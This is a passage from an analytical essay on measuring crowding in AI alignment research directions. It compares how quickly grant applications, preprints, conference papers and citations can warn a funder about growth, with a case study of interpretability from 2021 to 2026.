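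Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers over the whole period. Alignment training follows with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with 286, safeguards with 199 and scalable oversight with 164. The other 11 subdomains have 267 papers together. The interpretability total depends on how the model separated interpretability from explainable AI, which belongs to a different class. The team calls such boundaries fuzzy and has published the model's reasoning for each safety paper so that readers can check the classifications.

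AI control has only 9 papers in this record, and model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, have 5. Yet MATS had 13 streams in control and oversight in summer 2026, with 627 applicants. A funder who looked only at conference papers might conclude that hardly anyone worked on control. Some control papers may be among the 53 on monitoring, because each paper has only one subdomain, and others may have appeared as preprints or blog posts. Nine papers in eight years are too few to show whether a direction is becoming crowded.

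The count leaves out workshop papers and preprints, and the team describes it as a record of how safety fits into machine learning research rather than of the whole safety field. The team didn't score papers by their relevance to catastrophic risk because it found that language models judge this poorly. A narrow paper with little bearing on alignment can therefore count as much as an important one.

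### Who wrote the additional papers

The team also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programs and funders. It searched the first page and acknowledgments of each paper for names from a fixed list, and a language model checked each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link. The share with a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers with no link to any organisation or funder on the list account for about 85 percent of the growth in the number of papers between those years.

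These figures make it hard to infer the effect of one funder's push from the total number of papers. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5 percent of those searched and far more than for any other philanthropic funder. If such papers would otherwise make up 5 percent of a year's total, a push that doubled their number would raise that total by 5 percent. The total rose by 101 percent between 2024 and 2025.

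The team estimates that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the linked share in 2026 only from 16 to about 17 percent. Funders may also have more influence than the acknowledgments suggest, because a doctoral student who extends a grantee's paper has no reason to acknowledge the grantee's funder.

Counting only the papers that credit a funder would give a better idea of what its grantees produced, but oversubscription depends on everyone working in the direction. If most newcomers have no connection to the funder, the direction may stay crowded even if the funder stops making grants there.

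### Delays in peer review and publication

Journals differ a good deal in how long they take to publish an article. *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) uses the dates of 2,700 articles from 135 journals in nine fields. The table gives the average delay in months for six of the fields and for all nine together.

| Field | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
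|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All nine fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

These averages leave out any time an article spent at journals that rejected it, so the delay from first submission is often longer. They are also a poor guide to any single article, because more than half of the variation in review times was between articles in the same journal. Only 12 percent was between fields. The delay between acceptance and publication has probably shrunk since 2012, when most of these journals still collected articles into issues. Seven journals that had been open access from the start took 1.8 months to publish an accepted article.

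Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed dates. NeurIPS required full papers for its 2026 conference by 6 May, sent decisions on 24 September and scheduled the event for 6 to 13 December. Authors waited nearly five months for a decision and seven for the conference, which is faster than the average journal in any of the fields Björk and Solomon studied. But a team that finished its paper in late May had to wait for another conference's deadline, and a rejected paper had to go through review again elsewhere.

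Counts of accepted conference papers also update infrequently, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each publish one list a year. A funder gets three new figures a year, compared with twelve from monthly preprint counts, so a test that needs several high readings in a row would take more than a year to give a warning.

### How citations accumulate

A typical paper gains citations quickly for a few years and then more slowly as later work replaces it. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) reports that, in papers on language processing, citations peak soon after publication and then decline with a half-life of about four years. At that rate, a paper that gains 40 citations in its best year would gain about 20 in the fourth year after that.

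Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model of this process. In their model, three things determine a paper's chance of gaining another citation. Papers that already have many citations are easier to find and so attract more. Every paper's novelty fades with time. And some papers appeal to other researchers more than others do, a property that Wang and colleagues call fitness. Together these give the number of citations c that a paper has t years after publication:

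c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

- m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30.
- λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers.
- μ determines how soon the citations arrive. A paper with a low μ reaches its peak early.
- σ determines how widely the citations are spread over time.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

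As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m × (e^λ − 1). The eventual number of citations therefore depends on fitness but not on speed. The table applies the formula to two invented papers with λ = 1 and σ = 1. The "impact time", e^μ, is 3 years for the slow paper and 1.5 years for the fast one.

| Years since publication | Citations, slow paper | Citations, fast paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
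| 2 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 19 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | 43 |
| 10 | 43 | 49 |
| Eventual total | 52 | 52 |

After one year the fast paper has almost three times as many citations, although both will end up with the same number. Something similar happened at the biology journal *Cell*, where papers' impact time rose from 2.4 to 4 years between 1996 and 2005. The journal's impact factor, which counts only recent citations, fell even as the model's estimate of its papers' eventual citations rose by more than half. A funder relying on early citations would have thought the journal was declining.

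Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s. For 93.5 percent of the papers, the citation count 30 years after publication fell within the predicted range. But the model can't predict a revival of interest, such as the one in older superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors.

Later work has questioned the model. Guo and Suo (2014) argued in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* that the model's derivation contains a mathematical error. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968. They concluded that models of this kind would probably fail to predict the 50-year citation totals of highly cited papers from their first ten years, when those papers had looked much like the others. The curve still describes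 reasonably well how citations usually build up, but it is little help in identifying the most influential papers while they are new.

### Faster citations in machine learning

Machine learning papers cite newer work than papers in most other fields. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed the references of about 300,000 arXiv papers. The average age of work cited in machine learning papers fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 7.6 in 2022. Over the same period, it rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in a branch of particle physics and from 14.9 to 17.2 in a branch of mathematics. Part of the difference comes from growth, because a larger share of the papers in a fast-growing field are recent.

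Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, measured citation speed more directly, using 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to get there fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. They suggest that preprints and shared code were a major cause. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the data ending in 2024, since a paper from 2022 was included only if it reached 25 citations within about two years. But the fall was steepest between 2010 and 2019, when this problem would have been smaller.

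*Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) counted citations in May 2026 for 1,066 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. Of these, 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 and 41 of the 116 from 2024 had no citations yet. Among papers at least three years old, the uncited share settled at around 12 percent. A funder who checked citations a year after publication would have learned almost nothing about most of these papers.

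Averages in a small research direction can also depend on a single paper. The Brazilian conference's 2020 papers averaged 17.9 citations, the highest for any year, because one paper on a Portuguese language model had 1,008. The median was 4, about the same as in neighbouring years.

### Why rising citations can be a bad sign

A direction can gain citations because its results are useful or because more people are writing papers in it. Suppose each paper in a direction cites ten of the direction's papers from the previous year, and the direction produced 50 papers in the year before the table begins. Many newcomers then join, and more and more of their papers duplicate one another.

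| Year | Papers | Questions answered | Extra questions answered per extra paper | Citations to each paper from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 200 | 80 | – | 10 |

In year 2, 100 papers cite the previous year's 50 papers 1,000 times, so citations per paper double. Meanwhile, each additional paper adds less. The first 50 papers answer 0.8 questions each, the next 50 answer another 0.4 each, and the 100 after that answer only 0.2 each. Citations per paper fall in year 4 because the number of papers has stopped growing, even though the research direction is as crowded as in year 3.

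Citations per paper in this example depend only on growth. Each paper gets 10 if the number of papers stays level and 20 if it doubles. If the 200 papers in year 3 had answered 160 questions instead of 80, the direction would have been thriving, but the citation column would have been the same. A funder who took the doubling in citations per paper as evidence of value might have paid for more newcomers.

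Real citation data show the same association with growth. Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, studied articles from 2015 on more than 4,000 topics in eight disciplines. They measured how fast each topic grew over the next three years and controlled for journal, number of authors and length of reference list. Articles in fast-growing topics received more citations in all eight disciplines. In computational science, an article in a topic that doubled in size had nearly twice the odds of getting more than three citations as one in a topic that stayed the same size.

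Sjögårde and Didegah's study can't separate the possible causes of the link between a topic's growth and its citations. An important discovery may attract both citations and newcomers, in which case the citations reflect value. But they note that mediocre early papers can also benefit from a topic's growth, and that using citations to judge research may encourage people to publish on fashionable topics. The study also left out conference papers, so the effect could differ in size in machine learning.

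Growth can also push citation averages down. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) compared the number of AI conference papers each year with a measure of how well their citation impact kept pace with that number. In machine learning, the correlation was −0.94, so years with more papers tended to score lower. The busiest years were also the most recent, which could explain some of the correlation if the measure doesn't fully correct for the papers' age.

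The age of papers may also affect comparisons of citations between countries. In ETO's *AI safety*, an online data page, the number of articles with Indian authors increased about 16-fold between 2019 and 2024, and these articles averaged 13 citations each. The number with American authors increased by 66 percent, and they averaged 48. Many of the Indian articles have had little time to be cited, although this is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap. Comparisons between research directions should therefore count citations over the same period after publication, such as the first two years.

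Crowding may also change which papers get cited. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that as a field publishes more papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well known, and new ones rarely become highly cited. If this holds within alignment, a growing citation gap between a direction's established papers and its new ones might be a better warning than the average citation count. However, Chu and Evans acknowledge in the supplement that the passage of time could explain both the larger number of papers and the concentration of citations.

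Citation counts also rise because authors now cite more. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms* reports that the average NeurIPS paper listed about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022. *The Memory of Science* (2016) estimated that the total number of references across science doubles about every 12 years. At the three conferences in the 2026 count, the number of papers alone doubled about every 2.8 years between 2019 and 2025. A direction whose papers gained twice as many citations over 2.8 years might only have kept pace with the field.

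### The best case for citations

Despite these problems, citations have some advantages over the earlier indicators. They are public, so an outsider can examine a research direction without waiting for a funder to release application figures. They also cover people who never applied for a grant, and they go back much further than alignment funders' records. Wang and colleagues studied 463,348 physics papers from 1893 to 2010, whereas MATS's application figures cover five cohorts. Comparisons over such long periods need corrections for growth and longer reference lists.

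A citation, unlike an application or a preprint, is also some evidence that another researcher found a paper useful. Sjögårde and Didegah cite earlier studies that found higher citation counts among high-quality articles and award-winning work. The evidence is weaker when authors cite mainly out of habit or to build their reputations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database are not substantive, and that academics often write papers in order to be cited. In ETO's broader count, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles as a whole, so a high average evidently doesn't settle whether most of the papers are useful.

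To see who is citing the work, a funder could compare the citations between alignment directions with the number expected by chance, as Li and colleagues did for AI subfields. Suppose interpretability accounts for 20 percent of the alignment papers available to cite, and control researchers make 300 citations to alignment papers. We would expect 60 of those to go to interpretability by chance. If 90 did, control researchers would be citing interpretability 50 percent more than expected. Citations from other directions are better evidence of a direction's value than citations from within it, because newcomers crowding into the direction can't produce them by citing one another.

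For interpretability, such a comparison would have to combine the citations of different versions of the same paper. Li and colleagues warn that the database they used, OpenAlex, counts versions separately and may understate the citations of some famous papers. In the comments on the Claude-read database, a former member of the team behind Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site remarked that the arXiv versions of some of the site's papers have almost no citations. Other researchers presumably cite the originals on the website, so a search by arXiv number would make some of the best-known interpretability work look almost unused.

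## How long each indicator delays a warning after a funding push

A funder can count applications on the day a call closes, whereas citations take years to build up. Those dates alone don't determine how early a warning can come, because the funder also needs enough data to rule out chance, and somebody has to collect the data. The warning delay D is therefore the sum of three periods:

D = S + O + R

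- S, the step time, runs from the start of the funding push to the first applications, preprints or other events that the push could have caused.
- O, the observation time, is how long those events must accumulate before a rise stands out from ordinary variation.
- R, the reporting time, runs from the last observation needed to the day on which the funder can see the figures.

Suppose the first preprints from a funding call appear a year after it opens. If it takes four months of preprint counts to establish a rise, and someone publishes the counts six months after that, the warning comes 12 + 4 + 6 = 22 months after the call opens. Publishing the counts immediately would bring the warning forward by six months.

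### From an award to the first papers

Most of the evidence on step time comes from outside machine learning. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* (Riley, Bibb and colleagues, 2020) linked 27,016 NIH grants to the papers that credited them. The first paper came out an average of 15.2 months after the project started. The average was 22.4 months for behavioural and social research and 13.6 months for all other projects. Among those other projects, studies of people averaged 19.2 months, and work that involved neither people nor animals averaged 12.4. Only 2.4 percent of grants had no paper after five years.

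Many of these first papers probably describe work that began before the grant. Björk and Solomon found that biomedical articles took an average of 9.5 months from submission to publication. If that holds for the NIH papers, researchers outside the behavioural sciences submitted their first one about four months after the project started, which leaves little time to do the research. This is a rough estimate because the two averages come from different samples. But Riley and colleagues also discarded nearly 16,000 papers published before the grants they credited began, and they warn that investigators can credit a grant that contributed little.

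A funder watching for a rise in the number of papers may wait years for a warning, because most papers appear well after the award. Ihli (2016), in *Acknowledgement Lag and Impact*, matched journal articles from 2010 to 2014 with the National Science Foundation awards they acknowledged. In computer science, the median article appeared four years after the award, and only 27 percent appeared within two years. In physics, the median was three years, and 41 percent appeared within two.

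Grants may also add fewer papers than the number linked to them suggests. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* compared successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000. A standard research grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 percent, perhaps because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. At that rate, 60 grants would add one paper a month. Riley and colleagues linked an average of 17 papers to each of the later grants they studied. If 60 alignment grants each led to 17 papers over five years, and none of those papers would otherwise have been about alignment, they would add 17 a month. The LessWrong project's count for 2025 averages about 320 safety preprints a month, so 60 grants would increase monthly output by between 0.3 and 5 percent.

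Machine learning research is probably published faster than research in most of the fields these studies cover. Clinical research is among the slowest. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* found a median time to publication of 6.3 years. Alignment researchers rarely need to recruit patients, and they can post a preprint without waiting for a journal. Ihli's median of four years is probably also too long for alignment research, because it leaves out conference papers. The 12.4 months for NIH projects without human or animal subjects is a closer comparison, though it includes peer review, which a preprint doesn't need. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that a first preprint appears six months to a year after the work begins and that most of the papers come later.

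### Who responds to a targeted call

The step time also depends on whether a call attracts people who already do similar work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when NIH set money aside for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of funding to get them to change direction even slightly. Myers compared each proposal with the applicant's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives two documents a high similarity score if they share many rare terms. Scientists valued staying one standard deviation closer to their previous work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding.

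The probability of applying rose steeply among scientists whose work was closest to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less.

If alignment researchers behave in the same way, a call for interpretability proposals will first attract people who already work in or near interpretability. They can publish soon but add little to the crowding. An economist who has never trained a model adds a new researcher to the field, but may need a year or more to produce a first paper. An early rise in preprints could therefore come mostly from people who were already in or near the field, while the newcomers who matter more for oversubscription have yet to publish.

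Switching research topics is probably cheaper in alignment than in biomedicine. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning researcher can rent computing power and download other people's code. NIH also uses targeted calls to fill gaps in its portfolio, which tend to be topics that scientists find less attractive. Researchers might be much more willing to switch if a funder made a call for an already fashionable direction.

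### The UK Alignment Project as an example

The Alignment Project is useful for working out a timetable because the UK AI Security Institute published detailed plans for it. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed six weeks for applications and set November 2025 as the target for notifying applicants. Successful teams would then have two weeks to sign an agreement and two more to start work. The institute announced the awards in February 2026, though some teams may have heard, or even started, before then.

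The September 2026 preprint *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It appeared seven months after the announcement and about nine after the planned start of work, although other grantees may have posted something sooner. Its reference list includes a blog post from May 2026, so the authors were still working on the paper that spring or summer. They also disclose using AI to help generate ideas and carry out experiments, which is another reason to expect shorter delays than in the older NIH data.

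| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 July 2025 | Recorded |
| Applications close | 10 September 2025 | Recorded |
| Full applications due from shortlisted teams | 15 October 2025 | Planned |
| Funding decisions | 5–19 November 2025 | Planned |
| Work starts | By 3–17 December 2025 | Planned |
| Awards announced | February 2026 | Recorded |
| A preprint credits the fund | September 2026 | Recorded |
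| ICLR 2027 decisions | January 2027 | Assumed |
| Preprints start to rise, if grantees are slower | February 2027 | Assumed |
| NeurIPS 2027 decisions | September 2027 | Assumed |
| Two years of citations to the September preprint | September 2028 | Assumed |
| Two years of citations to the NeurIPS papers | September 2029 | Assumed |

The assumed conference dates follow each conference's usual calendar. A preprint finished in September 2026 would be about in time for ICLR 2027, and one finished in February 2027 could be submitted to NeurIPS that May.

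The UK AI Security Institute asked applicants to choose the research priority that their proposal mostly addressed, so its staff could count the applications in each area by 10 September 2025. Outsiders learned that there had been more than 800 applications only when the institute announced the awards five months later, and the announcement didn't break the total down by area.

The application form also asked for a timeline of deliverables and up to five relevant earlier outputs. Staff could use the timelines to forecast when papers would arrive, instead of relying on averages from biomedicine. They could compare the earlier outputs with the proposals, as Myers did, to estimate how many applicants were changing direction. Grantees were to receive monthly payments after reporting on their milestones, so the institute could follow their progress for months before the first preprint.

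### How many months of counts are enough

Monthly preprint counts vary by chance, so one more than usual doesn't show that there has been a funding push. In the simplest model, preprints are independent events with a constant average rate, so the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 4.5 for an average of 20.

Suppose a direction has long averaged 5 preprints a month and the rate suddenly doubles to 10. The funder wants less than a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and at least a 90 percent chance of noticing the doubling. Issuing a warning if 32 or more preprints appear in four months meets both conditions. The old rate would produce 20 preprints on average in that time, and 32 or more less than 1 percent of the time. The new rate would produce 40 on average, and 32 or more about 91 percent of the time. Three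 months would not be enough, because with a threshold that kept false alarms below 1 percent, the funder would notice the doubling only 79 percent of the time.

A direction that produces 50 preprints a month reaches the same expected count of 20 in 12 days. The table gives the observation time under this model and under three less convenient assumptions.

| Assumption | 5 a month | 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
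| The rate doubles at once, and the old rate is well known | 4 months | 12 days |
| As above, but the funder estimates the old rate from an equally short earlier period | 7–8 months | 3 weeks |
| As in the first row, but papers cluster, so the variance is three times as large | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| The rate climbs steadily and takes a year to double | 12 months | 5–6 months |

Preprints are likely to cluster, because authors finish papers around conference deadlines. A gradual rise is also more realistic than a sudden one and removes much of the large direction's advantage. With 50 preprints a month, the funder mostly has to wait for the rise itself rather than for the noise to average out.

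Doubling a direction's output also takes ten times as many extra papers if it publishes 50 preprints a month rather than five. If a funding push adds five preprints a month to the smaller direction, the funder can detect the increase in four months. If it adds five a month to the larger one, output rises by only 10 percent, and detecting the increase with the same standard of evidence takes about 27 months. A push on the scale of the Alignment Project could easily go undetected in the preprint count of a large direction.

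Small counts can mislead in the other direction too. In Silva's data, the number of agent foundations papers at the conferences rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

Applications come in one batch per round, so how soon a funder can detect an increase depends on whether it has a comparable earlier round. If it has one, a large increase would be obvious on the closing date, because chance variation in 800 applications is only about 28, or 3.5 percent. But the Alignment Project has had only one round, so its staff can see which areas attracted the most applications in 2025 but not whether interest in any of them was rising.

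### Waiting for someone to compile the figures

Reporting time can be longer than the other two periods combined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found no existing dataset of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, so it built one in 2026. The dataset starts in 2019, so its oldest papers had gone about seven years without being counted this way. Safety papers nearly quadrupled in 2024, an increase far too large to need a statistical test. The conferences had announced all those papers by the end of that year, but the count came out more than a year later.

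Regular trackers can also be slow. The series on ETO's data page ends in 2024, so a funder who relied on it in December 2026 would have no data from after the Alignment Project launched in July 2025. Silva's breakdown of safety papers by subfield, which covers 2020 to 2025, appeared only in November 2026.

Program staff usually have the figures for applications to mentors within days of the deadline but don't publish them. MATS published application figures for individual streams in May 2026, but a funder would have to ask most other programs for theirs.

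Reporting time is probably the easiest part of the delay to reduce. The conference team has released its code and classification instructions, so anyone could repeat the count as soon as a conference announces its decisions. A monthly preprint search is also easy to automate. Getting a table of applications by research direction from a program might take a single email, if the program collects that information and is willing to share it.

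### The delays compared

The next table adds up the three periods for a push that starts on 30 July 2025. Where only the month of an event is available, the delay runs to the end of that month.

The low case assumes that the funder has a comparable earlier figure and sees new data immediately, and that preprints in a large direction double in September 2026, the month of the recorded preprint. The last assumption is optimistic, because one preprint doesn't mean that volume has doubled.

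In the high case, the funder needs a second annual round of applications for comparison, then waits as long for publication as outsiders did the first time. In a small research direction, preprints start to rise in February 2027, must be observed for 12 months, and take another year to appear in a published count. Conference papers require a second annual list. The reporting time for both conference papers and citations is two years, roughly the current age of ETO's latest data. The mentorship figures assume that the push affects the next MATS round and that this round closes by the end of January 2026.

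| Indicator | Low case: S + O + R, in months | Earliest warning | High case: S + O + R, in months | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applications | 1.4 + 0 + 0 = 1.4 | 10 September 2025 | 1.4 + 12 + 5.6 = 19 | February 2027 |
| Applications to mentors | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | January 2026 | 6 + 12 + 3 = 21 | 10 May 2027 |
| Preprints | 14 + 1 + 0 = 15 | October 2026 | 19 + 12 + 12 = 43 | February 2029 |
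| Conference papers | 18 + 0 + 0 = 18 | January 2027 | 26 + 12 + 24 = 62 | September 2030 |
| Two-year citations | 14 + 24 + 0 = 38 | September 2028 | 26 + 24 + 24 = 74 | September 2031 |

If both series are well maintained, applications give a warning more than a year before preprints. A funder who has no earlier round to compare with and has to wait for published totals loses that advantage. Applications take 19 months to give a warning in the high case, and preprints take 15 months in the low case, so an outsider with an automated preprint search could detect a rise before one who waited for two rounds of application figures.

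Immediate reporting would reduce the high case from 43 to 31 months for preprints and from 62 to 38 for conference papers. Two-year citations would still take 50 months. Even in the low case they take more than three years, because the citations need two years to accumulate.

These are the earliest dates on which each indicator could justify a warning that more people are entering a research direction. Such growth doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has too many people.

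### What a delay costs

While a funder waits, people continue to enter the direction. If it has N researchers at the start and their number grows at a continuous rate g per year, the number added during a delay of D years is

N(e^(gD) − 1)

The table shows the result for a research direction that starts with 100 researchers. The lowest growth rate comes from the tally of technical AI safety staff, and the highest from the increase in accepted safety papers between 2024 and 2025. The middle rate is invented.

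| Growth per year | g | Added in two months | Added in one year | Added in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.19 | 3 | 21 | 77 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 6 | 40 | 174 |
| 101% | 0.70 | 12 | 101 | 713 |

The low-case delay is slightly under two months for grant applications, somewhat over one year for preprints, and close to three years for two-year citations. The 713 figure is unrealistic because it exceeds the roughly 620 full-time equivalents in the whole tally. The number of papers can grow faster than the number of people, especially if AI tools raise each author's output. Growth would slow as the supply of recruits ran out.

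The number of additional people understates how quickly the cost grows, because those who arrive early in the delay also spend longer in the crowded direction. The person-years that newcomers spend there before the warning are

N((e^(gD) − 1)/g − D)

At 40 percent growth, this comes to about half a person-year for a two-month delay, 19 for one year and 218 for three years. The three-year delay is 18 times as long as the two-month one but involves more than 400 times as many person-years. Most of that work may still have some value. If a newcomer adds 2 units a year in the crowded direction and could have added 5 elsewhere, as in the earlier example of directions A and B, the loss is 3 units per person-year.

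This calculation assumes that the direction is already oversubscribed when the push begins. If it isn't, the early part of the delay does no harm. Suppose the direction grows at the 40 percent rate and the preprint warning arrives after 15 months. By then, 52 people who would have added more elsewhere have joined if the direction was oversubscribed from the start, but only 12 if it became oversubscribed after a year. A funder who starts a push in a neglected direction can therefore tolerate a later warning than one who adds money to a popular direction.

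A warning also doesn't reverse entry that has already happened. People who have joined have funding agreements, half-finished projects and new skills, and Myers's results suggest that persuading them to change direction again would be expensive. The earliest date for a preprint warning was October 2026, when the Alignment Project's 60 teams already had their grants. The project's staff could have counted the applications in each area on 10 September 2025, about two months before they planned to decide which projects to fund.

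## Interpretability from 2021 to 2026: what each indicator showed and when

Interpretability has a better public record than most alignment directions. A funder named it in a 2021 funding call, a mentorship program decided in 2024 that it had too much interpretability work, and a leading team turned away from the field's most popular method in 2025. Nobody has established whether interpretability was ever oversubscribed, so there is no agreed event against which to time the indicators. We can still compare when each indicator changed and check whether they were consistent with each other.

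### Open Philanthropy's 2021 call

Asya Bergal, who ran Open Philanthropy's call for alignment proposals with Nick Beckstead, posted it on LessWrong as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* on 28 October 2021. The full text, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, covered four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years and had to describe their project in two to five pages.

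Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part. Its topics included neurons that respond to several unrelated features, and Open Philanthropy was especially interested in methods that would work on larger models. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that he was very excited about this kind of research, especially studies of small parts of models without too much concern for scale.

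Applications closed on 17 January 2022, a week later than planned. Each proposal had to fit one of the four directions, so staff could have counted the interpretability proposals 81 days after Bergal's post. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published such a count, and it released the first public figures with the awards in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the total at $14,459,002. Good Ventures (2022), which has the same title and was updated in May 2025, gives $16,604,737.

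Both versions name 24 recipients, six of them in interpretability, which is the number an even split between four directions would give. In the later version, seven recipients worked on human feedback and eight on truthful and honest AI. So Open Philanthropy funded some interpretability research but doesn't seem to have favoured it over the other directions.

Total spending on interpretability is hard to estimate. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1.04 million in itemised grants and concludes that scientific attention was about 37 times what this sum would predict. But if the 24 recipients of 2022 had received equal amounts, the six in interpretability would have received about $4.2 million in total. The genealogy puts grants that span several directions in a separate category, which probably explains the difference between the two figures. Its grant total also leaves out what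 companies such as Anthropic spend on their own teams, so the ratio of 37 is not good evidence that interpretability had too many people for its funding.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent. Many individual numbers, or neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret one at a time.

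A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to break the activations into separate concepts. It has a dictionary of m directions, d_1 to d_m, each of which should stand for one concept. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + f_m d_m

where f_i is the strength of concept i and can't be negative. In the original version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

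(squared error in reconstructing x) + λ(f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_m)

The second term penalises using many concepts at once, so most of the strengths end up at zero. The weight λ sets how heavy the penalty is. A higher λ gives a shorter list of concepts but a less accurate reconstruction. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest concepts.

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model in which it had amplified the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge constantly. The interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso recounts this history in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* and attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring,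 several of them through MATS.

### MATS reduces interpretability's share

MATS's winter 2023–24 program had 63 trainees, who started full-time research on 8 January 2024. MATS put interpretability at 44 percent of their research. It also reported that 52 percent of the talks at the final symposium featured some kind of interpretability, and 37 percent featured mechanistic interpretability.

In May 2024, MATS called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" in one of its cohorts. It said it would reduce the field's share and do more on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It gave its targets for the summer in a reply to a reader.

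| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |

Oversight and control would gain 10 percentage points, and interpretability and evaluations would together lose almost exactly that much. Evaluations were not due to grow that summer, despite the stated aim, perhaps because the targets also depended on which mentors were available.

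MATS made this change even though interpretability was the most popular research area among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors it had surveyed for its next two programs. A funder who went by demand alone would have added interpretability places. MATS wanted to know which mix of research would do the most good, which a survey of people's interests didn't measure.

The 44 percent figure, about 28 of the 63 trainees, depended heavily on one popular mentor. Nanda had 10 trainees in that cohort. If all 10 worked on interpretability, the share among everyone else was 18 out of 53, or 34 percent, which is close to the target for the summer. Nanda's stream could therefore account for most of the concentration MATS wanted to correct. The concentration was still real, but it is weaker evidence of a general rush into interpretability than the 44 percent figure suggests.

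Because MATS was growing, it could reduce interpretability's share of its research without reducing the number of fellows working on it. MATS reports that its January to March 2025 cohort had about 80 fellows and that it deliberately reduced this share. If the share was 35 percent, as planned for the previous summer, about 28 fellows worked on interpretability, the same number as a year earlier. For the 2025 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for a combined 223 places, so MATS could choose among far more projects than it could support.

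### What the paper counts showed

*A genealogy of AI safety* counted 34 interpretability preprints in 2020 and 69 in 2021. Most of that increase came before Open Philanthropy posted its call in late October, so the call can't have caused it. The table's last column excludes preprints on RLHF, which multiplied mainly for commercial reasons.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | Change from previous year | Per 100 safety preprints | Per 100 safety preprints other than RLHF |
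|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | +103% | 20 | 21 |
| 2022 | 81 | +17% | 19 | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | +54% | 14 | 20 |
| 2024 | 257 | +106% | 12 | 22 |
| 2025 | 657 | +156% | 17 | 32 |

The last column is approximate because it assumes that the safety total includes every RLHF preprint and that none of them also counts as interpretability. If these assumptions are roughly right, interpretability's share changed little relative to the rest of alignment research between 2021 and 2024. Its apparent decline in the fourth column came mostly from the boom in RLHF. Interpretability's share then rose from 22 to 32 percent in 2025.

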